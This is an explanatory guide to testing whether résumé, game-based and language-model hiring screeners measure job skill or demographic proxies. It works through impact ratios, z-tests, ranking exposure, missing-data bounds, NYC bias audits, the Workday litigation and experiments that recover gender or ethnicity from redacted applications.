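# How to test whether a hiring or ranking model measures skill or demographic proxies

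## What a screening model predicts, and what counts as skill or proxy

Employers that receive more applications than their staff can read often use software to choose which ones a person will see. A screening model scores, ranks or sorts job applicants before a person decides. Some screening models analyse résumés, others analyse recorded video interviews, and others use how an applicant plays a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms.

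Employment law restricts decisions based on certain characteristics, such as race, sex or age, called protected attributes. Builders normally keep these out of a model's inputs, but a postcode, a first name or a gap between jobs can carry some of the same information. When a model turns down more people from one group than from another, the employer, a regulator or an outside auditor has to find out whether its decisions depend on ability or on group membership.

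### From application to decision

The vendor pymetrics ran a fairly typical pipeline. Its models screened about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, and Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records. After applying for a position, an applicant played 12 or 16 online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. Software turned the gameplay into features, the measured variables that a model takes as input, and the model for that position used them to calculate a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 produced a "recommend" and a score below 0.5 produced a "do not recommend". The employer then decided whom to interview or hire.

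On average, 41.8% of applications missed the cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than anyone would read. Some clients preferred three colours or five tiers to a yes or no. Other employers ask for a ranked list. A recruiter who reads only the first 50 names on that list still sets a cutoff, but the score needed to make it depends on the strength of the pool.

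The person at the end of the hiring pipeline therefore decides only on the applicants who get that far. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a Fortune 500 firm where human recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, which is where employers most often use a model.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes two algorithms in a screening system. The screener takes an applicant's characteristics and returns a prediction, and the trainer builds the screener from past cases. To set up the trainer, people collect records of past workers, choose an outcome to predict and decide which features the trainer may use. The trainer then finds which features correlate with the outcome and how much weight each should get. If left-handed and right-handed police officers did equally well in the past records, handedness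 gets no weight, whatever the programmers believe about it. Finally, the builders check the screener on a holdout set of records that the trainer never used.

### The label decides what the model learns

A model's label is the recorded outcome that builders use to train or test it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department, which may want "good officers" but has to train its model on something it has recorded, such as arrests. Some officers make many arrests, and others are good at building rapport with residents. If the department trains on arrests, the model will rank highly the applicants who look likely to make arrests, and over time the department's staff will change to match.

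In hiring, that column is always a stand-in for ability, and the usual candidates differ a good deal.

One possible target for a screening model is past shortlisting decisions. Li, Raymond and Bergman trained one model to predict whom a firm's recruiters would interview and another to predict which applicants would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. They then compared the models' choices among applicants the firm had interviewed. Where the models disagreed, the firm hired 5–8% of the applicants preferred by the recruiter-imitating model and 17–20% of those preferred by the hire-predicting model. A model can evidently imitate recruiters' interview choices without learning much about who will get through the later interviews.

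Being hired is also an imperfect measure of ability. It depends on the applicant accepting the offer, and the panel that made the offers at this firm graded "cultural fit" along with technical skill. The model trained to predict hires would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%. A model could improve on the recruiters' hiring rate without that drop. Li and colleagues built another model that gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects it could estimate least precisely. It would have raised the share to 24.3%, and they estimate that the firm would have hired 27% of its picks, compared with 32% for the hire-predicting model and 10% for the human recruiters.

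Another stand-in is resemblance to current staff. For each position, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database of people who had played its games as negative ones. A model built this way learns what distinguishes current staff from the other players. Some of those differences may help in the job, and some may only reflect whom the employer hired before. Bommasani and colleagues found racial gaps in the recommendations even though the games contained no overt demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove such gaps before releasing a model.

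Performance ratings come closest to the work itself. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a review of 18 assessment vendors, found that vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or length of stay. The review warns that job evaluations can be biased against minorities. This is a form of label bias, an error in the label that differs systematically between groups. Ratings are also scarce because employers have them only for people they hired (researchers call such outcomes selective labels). In Li and colleagues' data, only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants had one.

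High accuracy does not make up for a label that measures skill poorly. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) modelled two kinds of past decision, the initial screening and the hiring manager's later choice. The screening model reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that 83% of the time it ranked a randomly chosen candidate who had passed above a randomly chosen one who had not. The hiring-manager model reached 0.68. Both models performed equally well for men and women, but these figures measure how well the models reproduce past decisions, not whether those decisions were fair. Recruiters who had been consistently unfair to women could have produced the same results.

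In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many organisations use general-purpose language models without training them on any hiring record. In that case there is no employer's label to inspect, so an auditor has to give the model applications to work out what it responds to.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example of a model learning the wrong thing from past applications is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project. The team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular job functions and locations, teaching each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

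Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to the programming skills that most applicants listed, but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

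Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but other terms could still have introduced bias. By the start of 2017 it had disbanded the team, partly because of the sex bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin does not say which outcome the engineers used as the label, so it is hard to tell how much of the bias came from past hiring decisions and how much from an applicant pool with few women.

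### Skill and proxies

Skill means the ability to do the job in question. Castleman and colleagues formalise this by dividing everything in an application into attributes that matter for performance in a given job and attributes that do not. The same attribute can matter for one job and not for another. Fluent Spanish is a qualification for a receptionist whose patients speak Spanish, but it is irrelevant for someone stacking shelves at night.

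A proxy is a feature that affects the score because it carries information about a protected attribute, beyond what it indicates about ability to do the job. The definition includes that last condition because many ordinary features carry both kinds of information. Spanish fluency is relevant to the receptionist's work and is also evidence of national origin. A long career break may mean that an applicant's knowledge of fast-moving software is out of date, but such breaks are also more common among women, who more often stop work to care for children. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) gives the example of a degree from Wellesley College, which is evidence of both a good education and the applicant's sex.

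Some definitions of a proxy require only correlation with a protected characteristic. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected basis, and the definition does not mention the score or the job. The rules have applied since October 1, 2025, according to *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025). They prohibit using such a proxy only when the use discriminates, and an employer may still have a defence.

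Correlation alone is a poor guide for an auditor. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) observes that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many features as proxies. He separates a feature's capacity to reveal the protected attribute from the model's use of the feature. A photograph reveals skin colour, but a model that takes photographs as input need not use that information. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) also requires both parts, with a very strict standard for the first. The proxy must predict the protected attribute perfectly, and it must have a causal effect on the output.

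Even capacity and use together may not be enough to make a feature a proxy. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, describe a model that predicts qualifications from the vocabulary of an application letter. Suppose education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious. The model will then score religious applicants lower on average, although vocabulary predicts qualifications through education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, would not call this proxy discrimination, since they define a proxy as a feature that predicts the outcome only because of its link with the protected attribute. Their clear example is a life insurer whose model uses membership of an online support group for people with a genetic disease.

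Hellman objects that this test is too narrow. A postcode can predict loan repayment partly because it correlates with race and partly because it correlates with wealth and income. It would still predict repayment with race held constant, so it is not a proxy under this test, even though postcodes are most people's standard example of one.

A little algebra shows what the disagreement is about. Let *y* be the label, let *x* be 1 for applicants who have some feature and 0 for the rest, and let *g* be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. Suppose that on average

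*y* = α + β*x* + γ*g*.

A linear model that sees *x* but not *g* gives the feature a weight of β + γδ, where δ is the share of B among applicants with the feature minus its share among applicants without it. The β part is the feature's association with the label among people in the same group. The γδ part comes from the group. Prince and Schwarcz reserve the word "proxy" for features where β is zero. Hellman's postcode has both parts. So it is often more useful to ask how much of a feature's weight comes from the group than whether the feature "is" a proxy. Some proposed remedies follow this reasoning. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) offer a method that removes the proxy effect and loses less accuracy than dropping the contentious variable.

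Some accounts define proxies by history or intention rather than statistics. On a historical account, a postcode is a proxy for race because past discrimination produced the correlation. Under US constitutional law, the test is intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a lifetime preference for veterans in Massachusetts state jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men, and its decision depended on whether the state had meant to select men. Hellman argues that choosing between such accounts requires first saying what discrimination is and why the law protects attributes such as race and sex. An auditor can leave that question to lawyers at first and measure what a feature reveals about those attributes, how much it changes the score, and whether it is related to the work.

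### An example with two groups

One weakness of the algebra is that *y* is the label, not ability. A small invented example shows the consequences.

An employer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 400 applicants can do the job. Past reviewers labelled all 400 able applicants in A suitable, but only 300 of the 400 in B, because the other 100 had career breaks. No able applicant in A had one. The reviewers labelled nobody suitable who could not do the job. A screening model is trained on these labels without names or a group field. It advances 80% of the applicants labelled suitable and 10% of everyone else.

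| | Group A | Group B | Visible to the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Able to do the job | 400 | 400 | No |
| Able, with a career break | 0 | 100 | No (the break is visible, the ability is not) |
| Labelled suitable | 400 | 300 | Yes |
| Labelled suitable and advanced (80%) | 320 | 240 | Yes |
| Not labelled suitable but advanced (10%) | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| All advanced | 380 | 310 | Yes |
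| Able and advanced | 320 | 250 | No |

The last row for group B consists of the 240 able applicants without a break and 10 of the 100 with one.

The career break works as a proxy here. Among able applicants it occurs only in group B, and it lowers the chance of advancing from 80% to 10%, even though these 100 people can do the job. The narrow statistical test would miss this because the break still predicts a bad label within group B, since the reviewers gave a bad label to every able applicant who had one. β is therefore negative, and a method that removes γδ leaves the penalty in place. Whether the reviewers disliked career breaks or the people who tend to take them would matter to a court that looks for intention, but the model's scores are the same in both cases.

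### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a screening model is biased may have any of these in mind:

- Do outcomes differ by group?
- Does the group influence the score, directly or through a proxy?
- Does the score predict performance in the job equally well for each group?

An auditor can answer the question about outcomes by counting, and the usual summary is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The ratio doesn't show what caused a gap. Kleinberg and colleagues list several possible causes: the screening rule, the choice of outcome to predict, the inputs, or real differences between the groups that arose earlier, for instance in badly funded schools. They imagine a security firm that requires guards to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. The rule would exclude more women than men without mentioning sex, and the dispute would be over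 whether guards need to run that fast.

Equal outcomes don't prove that a model ignores group membership either. If the applicants from one group are stronger, a model can penalise them for their group and still advance both groups at the same rate. A model that makes no use of group information, even indirectly, can still predict job performance better for one group than for another. For example, a test of written English may track performance closely among native speakers and poorly among everyone else.

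In the example, outcomes differ, with 380 people advancing from A and 310 from B. The model has no group field, so group doesn't affect the score directly, but it does affect it indirectly through the career break. Whether the model predicts equally well for both groups depends on what its predictions are checked against. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) note in *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work at Facebook, that popular fairness measures treat the recorded labels as the truth. By that standard the model looks even-handed, because in both groups it advances 80% of the applicants labelled suitable and 10% of the others. But it advances 320 of the 400 able people in A and only 250 of the 400 in B. The auditor can't make this second comparison, because the data has no column for ability.

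## Comparing selection rates between groups

An auditor can compare selection rates using only each applicant's group and the employer's record of whom the model advanced. The comparison doesn't require knowing who could have done the job, which employers rarely have on record. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who advanced divided by the number who applied. In the example, the rate is 380/1,000 = 0.38 for group A and 310/1,000 = 0.31 for group B.

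### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

Dividing 0.31 by 0.38 gives group B an impact ratio of 0.816. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

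The example narrowly passes. Four-fifths of 0.38 is 0.304, so the model would have failed if it had advanced 303 people from group B instead of 310.

A ratio on its own takes no account of how many people applied. Suppose a small employer gets 20 applications from each group and advances eight people from A and six from B. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but one more success in group B would raise it to 0.875. To judge whether a gap could easily be due to chance, auditors use a pooled two-proportion z-test. Let *a* and *b* be the two selection rates, and *m* and *n* the numbers of applicants in groups A and B. The test starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying chance of advancing, and estimates that chance by combining them:

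*p* = (*am* + *bn*) / (*m* + *n*)

It then divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if the assumption is true:

*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*)]

In the example, *p* is 690/2,000 = 0.345. The denominator is 0.0213, so *z* is 0.07/0.0213, or about 3.3. Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant when *z* reaches 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3.3 about once in a thousand times. For the small employer, *z* is only 0.7.

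The gap in the example is statistically significant but still passes the four-fifths rule. The two measures often give different results because *z* grows with the number of applicants and the ratio does not. With 100 applicants per group, the same rates of 0.38 and 0.31 would give a *z* of 1.0. With 100,000 per group, even rates of 0.380 and 0.375 would be significantly different, though few people would worry about a ratio of 0.99.

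Bommasani and colleagues count a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96. The example would not count, so the shortfall is also worth reporting. The shortfall here is 70, the number of extra people who would have advanced if the lower group's selection rate had matched the higher group's.

The ratio test also becomes easier to pass as selection rates rise. If a model advances 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84 and the model passes, although it rejects people from the second group four times as often.

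### Rankings have no single selection rate

When a model ranks applicants instead of accepting or rejecting each one, the selection rate depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads. Suppose the employer in the example ranks all 2,000 applicants. The 560 people whom the model advanced and past reviewers had labelled suitable come first, followed by the other 130 whom it advanced, then everyone else. Within each block, the order is unrelated to group. On average, the results would be as follows.

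| Recruiter reads the first | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 560 | 320 | 240 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 690 | 380 | 310 | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 473 | 0.90 | 2.4 |

The same ranking has adverse impact on both measures if the recruiter stops at 560, but passes the four-fifths rule if she stops at 690. The ratio rises because most of the able applicants with career breaks are in the last block. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio at the cutoffs recruiters actually use, and at a few on either side.

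New York City's rules use a different cutoff for tools that give scores. Auditors report the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. In the example, that means the first 1,000 places, where the ratio is a comfortable 0.90. This ratio is of little use to an employer that interviews only the first 70 people.

Even a ratio at the right cutoff treats first place and seventieth place alike. Position-weighted exposure deals with this by giving each place a weight for how much attention it is likely to get. A common choice for place *k* is

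*w*(*k*) = 1 / log₂(*k* + 1)

Weighting each place in a ranking by 1/log2(1 + rank) gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. A group's exposure is the average weight of its members' places. Dividing the lower exposure by the higher gives a ratio that works like the impact ratio.

In a ranked list of ten people, five from group A hold places 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and five from group B hold places 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. If the recruiter reads all ten names, both groups have the same selection rate. But the average exposure is 0.556 for group A and 0.352 for group B, a B-to-A ratio of 0.63.

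The weights are an assumption about recruiters' behaviour, so an auditor with records of which profiles recruiters opened should estimate the weights from those. If recruiters read every name down to a cutoff and none below it, every weight is 1 or 0 and exposure equals the selection rate. The exposure ratio can also mislead on short lists. If ten places alternate between the groups, starting with A, the ratio is only 0.80, because A has the higher place in each pair. One such list is not evidence of bias, but hundreds that all start with A would be.

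### Adverse impact at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, using pymetrics records that cover 3.4 million people and 1,746 positions. Researchers at the company had previously pooled all its recommendations and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under the US standard. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap when they pooled the data. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

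They then tested each position separately. US guidelines apply the standard job by job, and regulators designed it to examine one employer at a time, not a vendor with 156 clients. Following EEOC guidance, they included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

With hundreds of positions to test, some will look significant by luck. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which orders the tests by p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance), smallest first. With *N* tests, it compares the *k*th p-value with 0.05 × *k*/*N*. It then finds the last p-value on the list that is at or below its threshold, and counts that test and all those before it as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the results it flags are false alarms.

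| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

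After correction, 10.6% of the positions tested had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Many of these positions were popular, so they received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected counts may also matter, because a regulator can investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

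The shortfall was 11,513 recommendations for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants. Adding the missing recommendations would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, which is above the rate for white applicants. This can happen because the benchmark for each position is its most selected group, which isn't always white applicants. The pooled gap of six percentage points was therefore a poor measure of how much Black applicants lost at particular positions.

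### Why pooling hides the gaps

Dilution is part of the explanation. If nine positions out of ten pass, their applicants can outweigh those at the one that fails. Bommasani and colleagues found that even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on only eight and ten positions respectively.

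Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The tool could look fair if its recommendations for both kinds of job were averaged together.

Overall selection rates can mislead when groups apply for different jobs in different proportions. For example, group B could have a lower selection rate than group A for each of two jobs but a higher rate overall.

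| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position with a low bar | 180 of 200 (90%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Position with a high bar | 320 of 800 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.20 |

Most people from group B applied for positions where it was easy to advance, which raised the group's overall rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also create a large gap when a vendor's models treat both groups equally at every position, because one group applies mainly for competitive jobs.

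Testing each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each test, so moderate gaps are harder to detect. It also can't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of those who applied to ten positions received no recommendation from any of them, more than independent decisions would produce. An applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, so one poor session can count against them at several employers.

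### When applicants' race is unknown

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Some applicants chose not to give it, and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues used only the answers they had, without guessing the rest. They expect this led them to underestimate the total amount of adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

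That seems right for the number of people affected, but it is less clear for the 10.6% figure, because the positions they could test may not be typical of those they couldn't.

The effect of missing data depends on whose records are missing. Suppose 60% of the group records in the running example are lost at random. The selection rates stay at about 0.38 and 0.31, but with only 400 applicants known to be in each group, *z* drops from 3.3 to 2.1, and the gap is barely significant.

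Now suppose the loss is not random. Everyone in group A states their group. In group B, all 310 people who advanced state theirs, but only 460 of the 690 who did not advance do. The measured rate for B becomes 310/770, or 0.40, so an auditor who looked only at applicants who stated their group would conclude that B does better than A, when in fact it does worse.

Gerchick and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how far missing records could move a result. Suppose *n* known members of a group applied, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate could be anywhere between

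*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower figure is the selection rate if none of the unknown applicants advanced, and the upper figure is the rate if all of them did. Dividing both by the highest group selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

If 10% of the example's records are missing at random, the auditor knows of 900 applicants from B, 279 of whom advanced, and has 200 applicants of unknown group. If all 200 came from B, its rate could be as low as 0.254 (none of them advanced) or as high as 0.435 (all of them did), so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.15. With 60% missing, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.20 to 2.18, a range too wide to be useful. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. An auditor who knows how many of the unknown applicants advanced can also rule out some possibilities.

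### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish this kind of comparison. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor reports selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

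Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for these audits and found 116, published in 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, more applicants had missing information than complete information. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8. But when Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, 28% could have been below 0.8.

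The law also lets auditors use "test data", meaning anything other than records of the tool's real use, when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. Random scores will produce roughly equal selection rates for every group whatever the tool does, so such an audit doesn't test the tool. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

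Audits that used real data also had problems, because auditors may combine records from several employers and several kinds of job, with all the drawbacks of pooling. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers often could not tell whether it had. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which job the employer used the tool for. They also found identical results in reports from different employers, apparently because the reports drew on the same analysis.

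One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### The law in late 2026

US law has long allowed disparate impact claims against practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under the Civil Rights Act, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

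The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. A 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC announced it would end its investigations of them, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott to the agency's chair. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including those that contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the demographics of their workforces.

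The statute is still in force, so applicants can still sue. In the best-known case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join his age discrimination claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). According to the order, to win on disparate impact, plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue, and show that it caused the disparity.

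Like the running example, this case involves career breaks. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Workday's software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at job qualifications.

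More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but missing data is a problem here too. In November Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of its members. The company also said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data Workday handed over did not include it (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday tested its own tools for bias, but a magistrate judge ruled in May that attorney-client privilege protects the test data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The court will hear Workday's request to break up the group on March 9, 2027.

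The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which places extra duties on vendors and employers. Bommasani and colleagues say those duties start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has reportedly postponed them.

### What selection rates cannot show

Suppose the past reviewers in the example had been right, and the 100 applicants from group B with career breaks could not do the job. Then 400 people in A and 300 in B could do the job, and the model would advance 80% of the able applicants and 10% of the others in both groups. It would still advance 380 people from A and 310 from B, so the impact ratio would remain 0.816 and *z* would remain 3.3. An auditor who compares selection rates therefore can't tell whether the model measures ability equally well in both groups or rejects able people because of a proxy.

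The pymetrics results have the same limit. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. They could establish adverse impact, but not whether the rejected applicants would have done well in the jobs or whether another model would have served the employers equally well with smaller gaps in selection rates.

Equal selection rates are also inconclusive. A model that ignored the applications and advanced 34.5% of each group at random would have an impact ratio of 1, but it would advance only about 138 of the 400 able applicants in each group. The original model advanced 320 in A and 250 in B.

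An employer could also close the gap without fixing its cause. Suppose it keeps the original model and advances 70 more people from group B, chosen at random from those the model rejected. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 0.38. But only about 15 of the 70 could do the job, and of the 90 able applicants with career breaks whom the model rejected, about 81 would still be rejected.

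## Testing whether a model can infer group membership and whether it uses it

To find out whether a gap in selection rates comes from ability or from group membership, an auditor has to test whether group membership can be inferred from the application and whether the model's score depends on it. The second test is needed because the score may not depend on group membership even when the application reveals it.

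### Predicting the group from redacted applications

To test whether a model can infer group membership, an auditor collects applications from people who stated their group and removes names, photographs, contact details and anything else the employer would redact. The auditor then trains a classifier to predict the group from what remains and tests it on applications not used in training. If the classifier does better than guessing, the redacted applications still contain information about the group.

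The score a classifier can get by guessing depends on the measure. If 80% of applicants are men, a classifier that always predicts "man" is right 80% of the time. Auditors therefore use equal numbers from each group, or a measure that group sizes don't affect. One such measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. Another is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

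Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested résumés written by language models. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company, paired each profile with each of 40 names, and had the models write a résumé for every pair. They then deleted the names, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a classifier on word frequencies. All the résumés from one profile went into either the training set or the test set, so the classifier couldn't do well by recognising a profile. Its AUC for gender was 0.90 on ChatGPT's résumés, 0.92 on Gemini's and 0.75 on those of a smaller model, Qwen 8B. For German versus Turkish names, it was between 0.50 and 0.54. The most useful word for predicting gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist that the models used more often for women and that few redaction rules would remove.

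Résumés that people write themselves also reveal gender. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) starts with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. It matches men with women of similar experience, education and skills, so that a gender classifier can't rely on differences in occupation, and then removes more and more of the text.

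| Removed from the matched résumés | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.54 |

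Switching to a better classifier undid more than half of the effect of redaction. The last two figures probably overstate how well removing features works, because Parasurama and Sedoc removed them only from the test résumés and did not retrain BigBird. A classifier trained on résumés without those features might have found other clues.

A failure to recover the group can be useful evidence, because it limits how unequal a model's decisions can be. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, treat each decision as a crude guess about the applicant's group: everyone who advances is from group A and everyone else is from group B. With selection rates *a* and *b*, the balanced error rate of this guess is

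[(1 − *a*) + *b*] / 2

In the running example, the error is (0.62 + 0.31)/2 = 0.465. If the impact ratio were exactly 0.8, *a* would be 1.25*b* and the error would be 1/2 − *b*/8, or 0.461. The model's error is slightly higher, so it narrowly passes the four-fifths rule, as before. So if no classifier can get the error down to 1/2 − *b*/8, no model using the same data can fail the rule at selection rate *b*.

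Ruling out a failing ratio is hard for a selective employer. If only 5% of group B advance, the error threshold is 0.494, so even a classifier barely better than guessing leaves a failing ratio possible. The ethnicity classifier that Leininger and colleagues trained on Gemini's résumés was right 52% of the time, which would still be too accurate to rule one out at that selection rate.

### Which details reveal ethnicity

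Language models can infer an applicant's background without special training. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 résumés for Singapore job advertisements and made 40 further versions of each. The versions had no names, listed the same qualifications, and differed only in a final section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which the researchers chose to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman.

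The models identified ethnicity with macro-F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997. (F1 combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the groups, and 1 is perfect.) To see which details mattered, Tan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash repeat the task as they removed hobbies, then volunteering, then activities, then languages. Its ethnicity score stayed at about 0.97 or above until they removed languages, when it fell to 0.130. Its gender score fell earlier, from 0.980 with all four details to 0.861 without hobbies, 0.774 without volunteering as well, and 0.474 with only languages left.

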